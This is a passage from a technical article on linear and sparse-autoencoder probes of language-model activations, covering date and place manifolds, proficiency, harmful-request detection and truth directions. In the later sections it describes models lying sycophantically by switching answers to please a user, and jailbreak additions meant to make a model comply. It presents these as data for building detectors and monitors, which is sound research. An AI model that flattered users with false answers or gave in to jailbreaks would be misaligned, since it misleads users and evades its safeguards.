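As z goes from 1950 to 2020, φ(z) traces a curve. For places, which have two coordinates, it traces a surface. Such curved shapes are called manifolds.

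Modell applied the method to Llama-2-7B, using 29,503 of the songs, films and books and 17,381 of the US places, and training on half of each. For release dates, the most predictable function was very close to the year, so Gurnee and Tegmark had picked nearly the best target. For places, the most predictable function had a higher test R² than either latitude or longitude, and three functions were much more predictable than the rest.

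To interpret the functions, Modell rotated them so that each would be close to zero for most years or places. The rotated functions for time roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, though their test R² was only 0.34 to 0.44. Many of the functions for space picked out single US states. This kind of rotation tends to produce local patches on any map, so the patches are informative only because they matched states.

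This gives some support to a state-level version of the objection about country membership. If activations separate the states, a probe can predict latitude, or order places within the United States, by adding up state features. Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that models combine reference points at several scales, from countries down to neighbourhoods. Modell's results are consistent with that guess but do not show whether the states are separate features or parts of one smooth surface.

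Modell also tested whether the curve for dates affects the model's output, using 1,400 works, 200 from each decade. For each work, Modell added 100 × φ(z) to the activation at the last token of the title, in one layer at a time, and measured the probability of the model outputting a release year within two years of z. The effect was strongest at layer 8 or 14, depending on when the work had come out. It fell sharply after layer 15 and vanished from layer 20 onwards. The model could still complete the sentence with a year, except sometimes when the target was in the 1950s.

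Release dates remain easy to decode in the later layers, where steering has no effect. By then, attention layers have probably copied the date to later tokens, so changing it at the title's tokens comes too late. The layer where a probe scores best may therefore be a poor place to intervene.

The experiment did not compare the curve with a straight line through activation space, such as a ridge probe's direction. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) makes a related comparison on an artificial task where a model infers from its prompt which words are neighbours on a graph. Distances along a curved surface fitted to the activations matched the structure of the model's behaviour, while straight-line distances distorted it.

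### Language proficiency

The spatial probes carried over to unfamiliar countries, but Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) had less success with probes for language proficiency in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. They collected 6,049 texts by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages, each labelled with a level from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). They fitted probes to seven embedding models, which are language models trained to turn a text into a single vector. They measured agreement with the labels using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

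When the training and test texts came from the same nine corpora, average agreement was 0.587. When the test texts came from a corpus held out of training, it was 0.379. The paper gives the fall as 37.9%, but these figures give 35%. A baseline that used only the lengths of texts, sentences and words scored 0.446 and 0.336, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

A probe can narrow down a text's level by recognising the corpus from its language or topic, without measuring how well the text is written. Recognising a place's country narrows down its location in much the same way. In the Italian corpus, 96% of the texts are at level A2 or B1, while in one of the English corpora all but one of the 488 texts are at B1 or above. Some of the fall may also come from the labels. In one corpus they are based on the course a student attended and in another on crowdsourced comparisons,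 so even a perfect measure of proficiency would disagree with some of them.

The probes differed in what they assumed about the levels. Ridge treats them as equally spaced numbers, ordinal regression learns the spacing, and logistic regression treats them as separate classes. The other two were MLPs, one predicting a number and the other a class. The table gives the probes' agreement for two of the models, averaged over layers.

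| Probe | Qwen3-8B, same corpora | Qwen3-8B, new corpus | E5-Large, same corpora | E5-Large, new corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| MLP, number | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| MLP, class | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The fall occurred with every type of probe, and the best type depended on the model. On a new corpus, ridge was the worst type for Qwen3-8B and the best for E5-Large. In a smaller Qwen3 model, the ridge probe got worse after about layer 25 and often predicted levels outside the scale. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the model's representation of proficiency changes from linear to nonlinear at that point.

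The ridge penalty is another possible cause, because they fixed it at 1 for every model and layer. The first experiment had about 4,840 texts available for training, and three of the models, including Qwen3-8B, have activations with 4,096 coordinates. When these two numbers are so close, a weakly penalised probe can fit nearly every label, but only by using large weights that also fit the noise. Karkada and colleagues found that the test error of their year probes peaked when the number of components equalled the number of training examples. In the three models with 4,096 coordinates, ridge scored 0.075 to 0.152 below logistic regression on familiar corpora. In the other four, which have between 768 and 2,560 coordinates, it was at most 0.03 below and sometimes ahead. Tuning the penalty for each layer, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, would show how much of the difference comes from fixing it at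 1.

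## Sparse autoencoder features on 113 classification tasks

Sparse probes need coordinates that line up with concepts, and there is little reason to expect this of the residual stream's coordinates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces them with a much larger set of learned coordinates, called latents, many of which respond to something a person can name. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse probes on these latents with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks and found that the sparse probes mostly did no better.

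### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into latents z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is one item of the SAE's dictionary, a fixed direction in the residual stream, and the matching entry of z is the strength of that item. Researchers train both matrices on activations from a large amount of text, without labels, by minimising

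‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most latents at zero. Later designs achieve sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the few largest latents for each activation, and a JumpReLU SAE sets every latent below a learned threshold to zero. An SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary, and its L0 is the average number that are non-zero at a token. One of the SAEs in the study has a width of about 131,000 and an L0 of 114.

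Sparse autoencoder latents might help a probe because Ng's bound on the number of examples that L1 logistic regression needs grows only logarithmically with the number of coordinates. Moving from the 3,584 coordinates of Gemma-2-9B's residual stream to 131,000 latents multiplies the number of coordinates by 37 but raises its logarithm by only 44%. If a handful of latents carried the concept, a probe could find them from few examples and would have less freedom to fit wrong labels or spurious features.

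But the reconstruction is never exact, so the latents may lose information that the probe needs. The dictionary may also lack a latent for the concept, because the SAE learns to reconstruct activations on typical text, not to predict the task's labels.

### The tasks and the comparison

The 113 tasks all have yes-or-no labels. They include predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a place is in Manhattan and whether a message is spam. Kantamneni and colleagues ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and saved the layer 20 activation at the last token. They used JumpReLU SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection.

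To build an SAE probe, they ranked the latents by Gurnee and colleagues' mean-difference method, kept the top k and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They chose k = 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and k = 128 for higher scores. In preliminary tests with k up to 512, scores on almost every task kept rising with k, so one latent seldom captured everything useful about a concept. SAEs with a higher L0 also gave better probes, while width made little difference.

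The five baselines used the raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which was most often the best;
- logistic regression on the largest principal components;
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- an MLP probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues asked how much a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to the available methods. They picked the method with the best validation AUROC, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and SAE probes together, and compared the test scores of the two choices. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline on test data would favour whichever group had more probes to choose from. For example, if the best baseline scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on test data, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, adding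 the SAE probe changes the choice and lowers the test score by 0.02.

This procedure fails if the validation data do not resemble the test data, so for noisy labels and shifted text they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What they varied | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample data | up to 1,024 balanced examples | slight loss when added |
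| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | no gain when added |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive | no gain when added |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | no better than logistic regression |
| Shifted text | eight tasks with new test sets | often worse than logistic regression |

With ample data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. With very few examples it chose SAE probes much more often, largely because many methods tied with a perfect validation score and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding SAE probes again brought no average gain with ample data, scarce data or imbalanced classes, and it did not help with noisy labels either.

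Choosing layer 20 because the baselines did best there may have put SAE probes at a disadvantage, but using test scores to decide which SAEs and values of k to keep would have helped SAE probes slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Later designs gave slightly better probes on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

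In an account of using SAE probes to detect personal data, the interpretability company Goodfire argues that recent evaluations may underestimate these probes because most used clean labels and little distribution shift. The 113-task study included both label noise and distribution shift, but it flipped labels at random, whereas human annotators tend to make systematic mistakes. It tested distribution shift on only eight tasks.

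### The "living room" latent

Three of the shifted tasks had English training texts and translated test texts. Three others involved classifying historical figures by gender, nationality or occupation, and their test sets used altered names or cartoon characters. The last two used harder versions of established tests of grammaticality and entailment. Each test set had 300 examples.

One of the translated tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its AUROC in French was still above 0.5, so it must have responded to something in some of the French texts.

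The latent had a clear, accurate description ("mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments"), but the description did not indicate that the latent was limited to English. One likely cause is that the SAE learned its dictionary mostly from English text. A latent for the English phrase helps reconstruct English activations, even if the language model also has a representation of the idea that is shared across languages.

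To test whether spurious latents also contributed to the failures, the researchers tried removing them. For three tasks on which SAE probes had generalised badly, they took the eight latents with the largest mean differences and had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it. They then told another model, OpenAI's o1, how the test data would differ and had it rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. Finally, they built probes from the top-ranked latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

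Pruning the probe from eight latents to the top one raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. The paper also reports an increase of 0.077 for the third task, identifying politicians, but this is almost certainly a decrease, because the paper lists the task as one where pruning failed and concludes that the probe needed all eight latents.

o1's ranking was unreliable. For "living room", it gave the lowest rank to a latent described as relating to laboratory equipment, but that latent had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.65. The gains from pruning were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift. Spurious latents therefore explain only a little of the drop, and much of it comes from relevant latents that stop working on the new texts.

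### Harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger test of generalisation on one concept in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply. Others set a harmless task on harmful text, such as counting its words. The 3,850 shifted test examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from training.

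Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the shifted data. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training set. About 20 latents were enough for a probe to do well on test data like the training data, but such probes did clearly worse on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. These probes could use any number of coordinates, but they too did significantly worse than probes on x when the data shifted. The SAE had therefore discarded useful information that a less sparse probe could not recover. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

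Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to drawing conclusions about SAEs from such tests. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable parts, sparse probes on its latents might not generalise much better than dense ones. In Marks's view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which need not be true. Marks thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a classifier may use.

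Marks and colleagues had done this earlier to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without labelled data that separated the two. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well on the same task, so the task was easier than it had seemed. The pruning experiment took a similar approach, but a language model decided what to prune. The objection does not explain why probes on the reconstruction did badly, because those probes were dense.

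### What the latents revealed about the data

Looking at a probe's latents can show what it relies on. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text in CoLA, a widely used set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. It fired on some sentences that the dataset labels as grammatical, such as "He will can go". The majority judgement of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 CoLA sentences. An earlier check with native speakers found 13% disagreement, so some of the models' judgements may have been wrong.

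They then trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. Overall accuracy was about the same for a classifier based on this single latent, an SAE probe with 128 latents, and logistic regression on raw activations. On the sentences where the vote differed from the original label, the single latent did best and logistic regression did worst.

This is only weak evidence that SAE probes resist bad labels, as people had hoped. With two classes, agreeing with the vote on these sentences means disagreeing with the original label. A classifier that had learned the original labels perfectly would therefore never agree with the vote on them, while random guessing would agree about half the time. Because overall accuracy was about equal, the single latent must have done worse on the remaining sentences.

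Another dataset's task was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. One latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 and fired mainly on punctuation. It scored well because of a flaw in the data, in which the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. The researchers had to look at the text that activated the latent to find this flaw, because the latent's automatic description, which mentioned statistics and measurements, would not have revealed it.

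In a third case, the same latent separated short passages from long ones with an AUROC of 1.00 and reached about 0.99 on three tasks about news topics. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that text length predicted the labels in those tasks. High scores on them are therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the topic.

Logistic regression could also reveal the first two problems. Among the CoLA sentences labelled grammatical, most of those it most confidently classed as ungrammatical were in fact ungrammatical. For the ChatGPT task, the researchers applied the trained probe to 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation marks.

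SAEs make such checks easier, since public websites show what activates each latent. They may also reveal weaker influences on a probe. If a linear probe relies mainly on the intended concept and slightly on punctuation, its highest-scoring tokens may all reflect the concept, whereas an SAE probe lists punctuation as a separate latent. Smith and colleagues used SAE probes to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, and removed them before making the comparison, which may have helped their linear probes.

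### Earlier successes and stronger baselines

Two other studies had found an advantage for SAE probes. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Gallifant and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), found an advantage on safety-related datasets. Both studies combined latents from every token in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token.

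The choice of baseline mattered. Bricken and colleagues trained probes on the maximum of each SAE latent over the tokens and, as a baseline, on the maximum of each residual-stream coordinate. The maximum of a latent shows how strongly its concept appears anywhere in the text, but a residual-stream coordinate mixes many concepts, so its maximum has no such meaning. Probes on the coordinate maxima did poorly. Gallifant and colleagues compared pooled SAE probes only with baselines that read a single token.

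Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the apparent advantage and then removed much of it. SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks when both they and the baselines used only the last token. Taking the maximum of each latent over the tokens raised this to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine tokens, using an attention probe. The paper describes a sample of 60 tasks but lists results for 46, and the three rates match one, nine and four wins out of 46, so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of five tasks.

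The AUROCs for four of these tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Logistic regression, last token | Best SAE probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Sadness in tweets | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Happiness in tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |

In the first three rows, the SAE probe beats the weaker baseline but not the stronger one. Most of its apparent advantage came from using more of the text.

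Gallifant and colleagues had also set each latent to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues found that doing this with the same threshold made SAE probes worse.

### One to ten positive examples

When data is scarce, it is usually because one class has few examples. Someone who wants to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour may have three examples of it and thousands of ordinary texts. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this situation with spam emails and with an honesty benchmark in which prompts pressure a model to contradict its beliefs. They compared training on a few positive examples and many negative ones (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) with training on equal numbers of each.

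A difference-of-means probe shows why extra negatives can help. Suppose a coordinate has variance σ² within each class. With p positive and n negative examples, the noise in the difference of means has variance

σ² (1/p + 1/n)

With five examples of each class, the noise is 0.40σ². Raising the number of negatives to 1,750 halves it to 0.20σ², but more negatives cannot reduce it below σ²/p, where p is the number of positives. With 150 positives, the noise is already small, so halving it makes little practical difference.

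The results fit this pattern. With one to ten positive examples, using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. On text messages instead of emails, the benefit mostly disappeared. With one to ten positives, the AUROC rose by 0.012, but recall at a threshold that flags 1% of negatives fell by 0.031.

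Tyagi and Heimersheim also used a language model to write more spam emails based on the real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Results got worse when the number of positives reached ten or twenty times the original, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails.

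The effects depended on the type of probe:

- SAE probes kept improving even with twenty times as many positives.
- Linear probes improved moderately, and the benefit tapered off at the highest ratios.
- Cosine-similarity probes, which compare a text with the mean activation of each class, got much worse. Many similar generated emails can move the mean of the positive class away from real spam.
- Attention probes had a lower AUROC when negatives greatly outnumbered positives, but often had high recall after balanced training.

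The SAE result is the clearest sign of a useful bias in these experiments. The latents may restrict a probe enough to keep it from learning the quirks of generated text. The result comes from a single task, though, and spam is an easy concept for current models.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that probes were significantly more accurate when the model also received a prompt about the task.

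### Unfamiliar combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that the failure of SAEs is no reason to go back to linear probes. Both methods, they say, have trouble with compositional generalisation, which means handling familiar concepts in new combinations. They start from the assumption that an activation is a sum of concept directions,

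x = Dc

where the columns of D are the directions and c holds the strength of each concept. In superposition, many different values of c give the same x. The model then represents each concept linearly, but a linear probe may be unable to recover it.

Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), and we want to detect the first. The positive training examples all contain the first and second concepts, giving the activation (1.6, 0.8), and the negative examples contain the second and third, giving (−0.2, 0.2). A difference-of-means probe has the direction (1.8, 0.6) and a threshold halfway between the classes, at 1.56. The positive examples score 3.36 and the negative examples score −0.24, so the probe classifies all of them correctly.

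Suppose the first and third concepts appear together for the first time. The activation is (0.2, −0.6), which scores 0, so the probe misses the first concept. A probe on the first coordinate with a threshold of zero would have classified all three combinations correctly, but with a narrower margin on the training data.

Someone who knew the three directions could solve the problem without any training examples. The only way to write (0.2, −0.6) as a sum of two of the directions with positive strengths is to use the first and the third. Sparse coding generalises this idea. For each activation, it searches for the strengths c that minimise

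½‖x − Dc‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|

An SAE's encoder replaces this search with a single calculation learned from typical text, so its result may also depend on which concepts usually occur together.

The theory suggests this difference could be large. Leaving out constant factors, recovering k active concepts out of N takes about k ln(N/k) dimensions with a nonlinear method and k² ln(N/k)/ln k with a linear one. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, that gives about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. A typical activation has 4,096, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one. These figures are rough because the constants are unknown. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, sparse coding needed about twice as many dimensions as the nonlinear formula gives, which would still be under 4,096 here.

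Those simulations generated activations from 50 to 10,000 known concepts and withheld some combinations of concepts from training. The label was whether one concept had a strength above 0.5. Sparse coding with the true directions had an accuracy of about 0.97 on the withheld combinations, however many concepts there were. With directions learned from the data, it reached 0.92 for up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe, but it did worse than the linear probe with many more concepts. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations for any number of concepts.

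The SAE's dictionary was a bigger problem than its encoder. When the researchers kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with sparse coding, the results hardly improved, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. Learning the directions by sparse coding also failed when there were many concepts. With 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, an angle of roughly 76 degrees.

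Marks doubted whether a perfect decomposition would help. It did help in these simulations, but they were designed so that the label depended on a single concept in the dictionary. A judgement such as whether a request is harmful may depend on many concepts.

There is much less evidence from language models. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe on raw activations 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the three were within 0.2 points of each other. The linear probe therefore did almost as well as sparse coding on real activations, and it did not need a dictionary. All these test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, and no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, so the advice in the paper's title is supported only by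 simulations.

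## Truth probes across types of statement

A truth probe can work on one type of statement and fail on another. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark asked whether language models have a single representation of truth that covers statements with different topics and structures. Some earlier truth probes had failed when researchers added "not" to the test sentences, which suggested that the probes had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data.

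### The statements

Marks and Tegmark built several datasets of simple statements, each from a fixed template. Some statements place a city in a country, others translate a Spanish word, and others compare two numbers. Further datasets negate the statements about cities and Spanish words, or join two statements about cities with "and" or "or". For false statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark picked the wrong country at random, with probability proportional to how often it appeared in the true statements. A probe therefore couldn't succeed by learning that statements ending in "China" are usually true.

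A probe might also detect likely text instead of true text. For the Spanish translations, the truth of a statement correlated at 0.95 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave it, but for the negated translations the correlation was −0.89. Negation reverses the relationship because after "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The negated datasets therefore help to separate truth from likelihood. Marks and Tegmark also made a dataset of 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely.

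To choose which activations to probe, they ran the model on a prompt that asked whether Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Replacing activations at the end of the statement, including those at its full stop, had a large effect, so they trained their probes there.

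### Transfer between datasets

The comparison covered logistic regression, the difference of means and contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS needs pairs of statements with opposite truth values, but it doesn't need labels for which statement is true. It looks for a direction along which the statements in each pair are far apart.

The three methods transferred about equally well on average in the 13B and 70B models, but the difference of means did worse in the 7B model. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data mainly improved accuracy on negated Spanish translations. In the two larger models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations with all three methods. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to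 be unlikely, so the truth probes were detecting more than likelihood.

Transfer between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements may depend on model size. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the 13B model's activations, the direction from false to true for one kind of statement was the opposite of that for the other, so a probe trained on one could mistake true for false on the other. In the 70B model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction.

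### Why equally accurate probes can differ in causal effect

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses each direction. They gave the model labelled examples of Spanish translations and a new one to judge, and added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the new statement. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement produced the probe's score for the average true one. An effect of 0 means the model's answers did not change, and an effect of 1 means it called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The table gives the effects on false statements.

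| Training data | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Logistic regression, 70B | Difference of means, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

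CCS had effects similar to those of logistic regression. The difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons that used truth datasets, including those from the reverse experiment, which made true statements look false. Yet all three methods were about equally accurate on these translations.

The earlier example with truth along (1, 0) and an unrelated property along (1.2, 1.6) shows how this can happen. The difference of means was (2, 0), while logistic regression chose (4, −3) to cancel the unrelated property. With Marks and Tegmark's scaling, the vector to add for a probe with weights w is

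(w·m / ‖w‖²) w

where m is the difference of means. This is the projection of m onto the probe's direction, so it is never longer than m. For logistic regression, it comes to (1.28, −0.96), which equals the full change in truth plus an unwanted change of −0.6 in the other property. If a later layer reads truth along (1, 0), the difference of means moves its reading by 2 and logistic regression moves it by only 1.28. If the layer reads along (4, −3), both have the full effect.

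The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for changing it, because detection depends on what else varies in the data and changing the concept depends on how later layers use the activation. A logistic probe with thousands of coordinates can put much of its weight on directions that help cancel noise but barely affect the model's output.

A large causal effect does not prove that a direction represents truth. The difference of means for likely text was a poor truth probe but had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model, probably because truth and likelihood almost coincide for Spanish translations. Accuracy can also rise while the causal effect falls. Adding "smaller than" to the "larger than" data made the probes more accurate on the translations, but cut the effect of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26 in the same model. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation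 for this.

### Negation and the two-direction account

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the failures on negated statements. They model the activation for a statement as

μ + τg + τpq

where μ is the average for its topic, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. The vector g is a general truth direction. The role of the vector q depends on the form of the statement: true statements lie further along it than false ones if they are affirmative, and less far if they are negated.

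The difference of means is then 2(g + q) for affirmative statements and 2(g − q) for negated ones. If we train a probe on affirmative statements and test it on negated ones, its ability to separate true from false depends on

(g + q)·(g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

On negated statements, the probe is at chance if g and q have the same length, and it gets them backwards if q is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves g.

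Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions, g and q, to activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements on six topics. On topics held out of training, g classified both kinds of statement well, while q was accurate for affirmative statements but almost always wrong for negated ones. Adding statements with "and" and "or" did not reveal a third direction of comparable importance. However, true and false statements about cities remained separable even after both g and q were removed, so the activations also contained topic-specific features that correlated with truth.

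The classifier uses g and adjusts for negation and statement length. The table compares its accuracy with that of two other methods trained on the same statements.

| Test | Bürger and colleagues | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Diverse statements and ones with "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

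Logistic regression did equally well on statements like the training data but worse on unfamiliar ones, so the choice of probe mattered even when the probes were trained on the same data. The fitted g is half the difference of means, averaged over topics, when the data is balanced. The result therefore fits Marks and Tegmark's argument for the difference of means, although the adjustments for negation and length may account for some of the advantage over logistic regression.

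In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, q accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and g for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, g dominated. By the formula above, a probe trained on affirmative statements should reverse the labels of negated ones in early layers, be near chance on them around layer 12, and classify them correctly in later layers. Poulis and colleagues did find an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements about cities in layers 4 to 10, and good transfer from the middle layers onwards. The same probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4, so testing on those alone would not have revealed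 the problem.

They conclude that the two-direction account describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth. Marks and Tegmark's plots of Llama-2-13B also suggest this. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and finally aligned. For simple negation, moving the probe to a later layer can therefore fix the failure without new training data.

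### Five types of truth and two types of lie

Negation is a small change compared with going from geography to ethics. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested five types of truth:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle;
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as what follows from two premises;
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*;
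- ethical, such as whether an action was wrong.

They added two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. In the honest cases, the user preferred the answer the model had already given, so the model agreed with the user in both the honest and dishonest cases.

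In the second dataset, expectation-inverted lying, the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then counts as a lie because it goes against the user's request.

Ying and colleagues trained logistic probes on Llama-3.3-70B, using activations averaged over the tokens of each response. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and the probes for the five types of truth transferred well to one another's domains. On the two lying datasets, probes for ordinary truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55. In the other direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth.

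The expectation-inverted result depends partly on how the labels are defined. They are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that measured literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0. A score near 0.5 means the probe tracked neither literal truth nor what the user expected. The sycophancy result shows more clearly that the probe failed to transfer.

A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general truth directions exist and that training on one domain often fails to find them. But the joint probe was trained on every domain it was tested on, so it could have combined several specific directions into one that works on all of them. To do well on the expectation-inverted data, it also had to score true statements lower than false ones under that prompt, so it can't be a pure measure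 of literal truth.

The sycophancy failure also depends on the model's training. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which had not been trained as chat assistants, probes for factual types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar difference in how closely the probe directions agreed, but only with a stronger regularisation penalty, so some of the apparent change in the model may depend on the probe.

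### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine similarity of their weights. A low cosine seems to show that the probes detect different things, but it ignores how much the activations vary along each direction. Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes this into account. For probes with weights u and v, it is

uᵀΣv / √((uᵀΣu)(vᵀΣv))

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

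Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 0.01. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem to be nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is

(9 − 9 × 0.01) / (9 + 9 × 0.01) = 0.98

because the second coordinate hardly varies and the scores depend almost entirely on the first. The reverse can also happen. The probes (1, 3) and (0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.95 but a Mahalanobis cosine of only 0.10.

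In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions effectively carried the variation, so the ordinary cosine was mostly noise. It was close to zero even between the definitional and empirical probes, although the definitional probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on the empirical data. Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

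A strong relationship is expected because a probe trained on the test domain nearly reproduces that domain's labels, so a transferred probe whose scores correlate with its scores will also do well. The measure needs labelled examples from the test domain, so it can't predict transfer to a domain without labels. It is most useful for correcting studies that infer separate notions of truth from a low ordinary cosine similarity.

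### General and domain-specific directions

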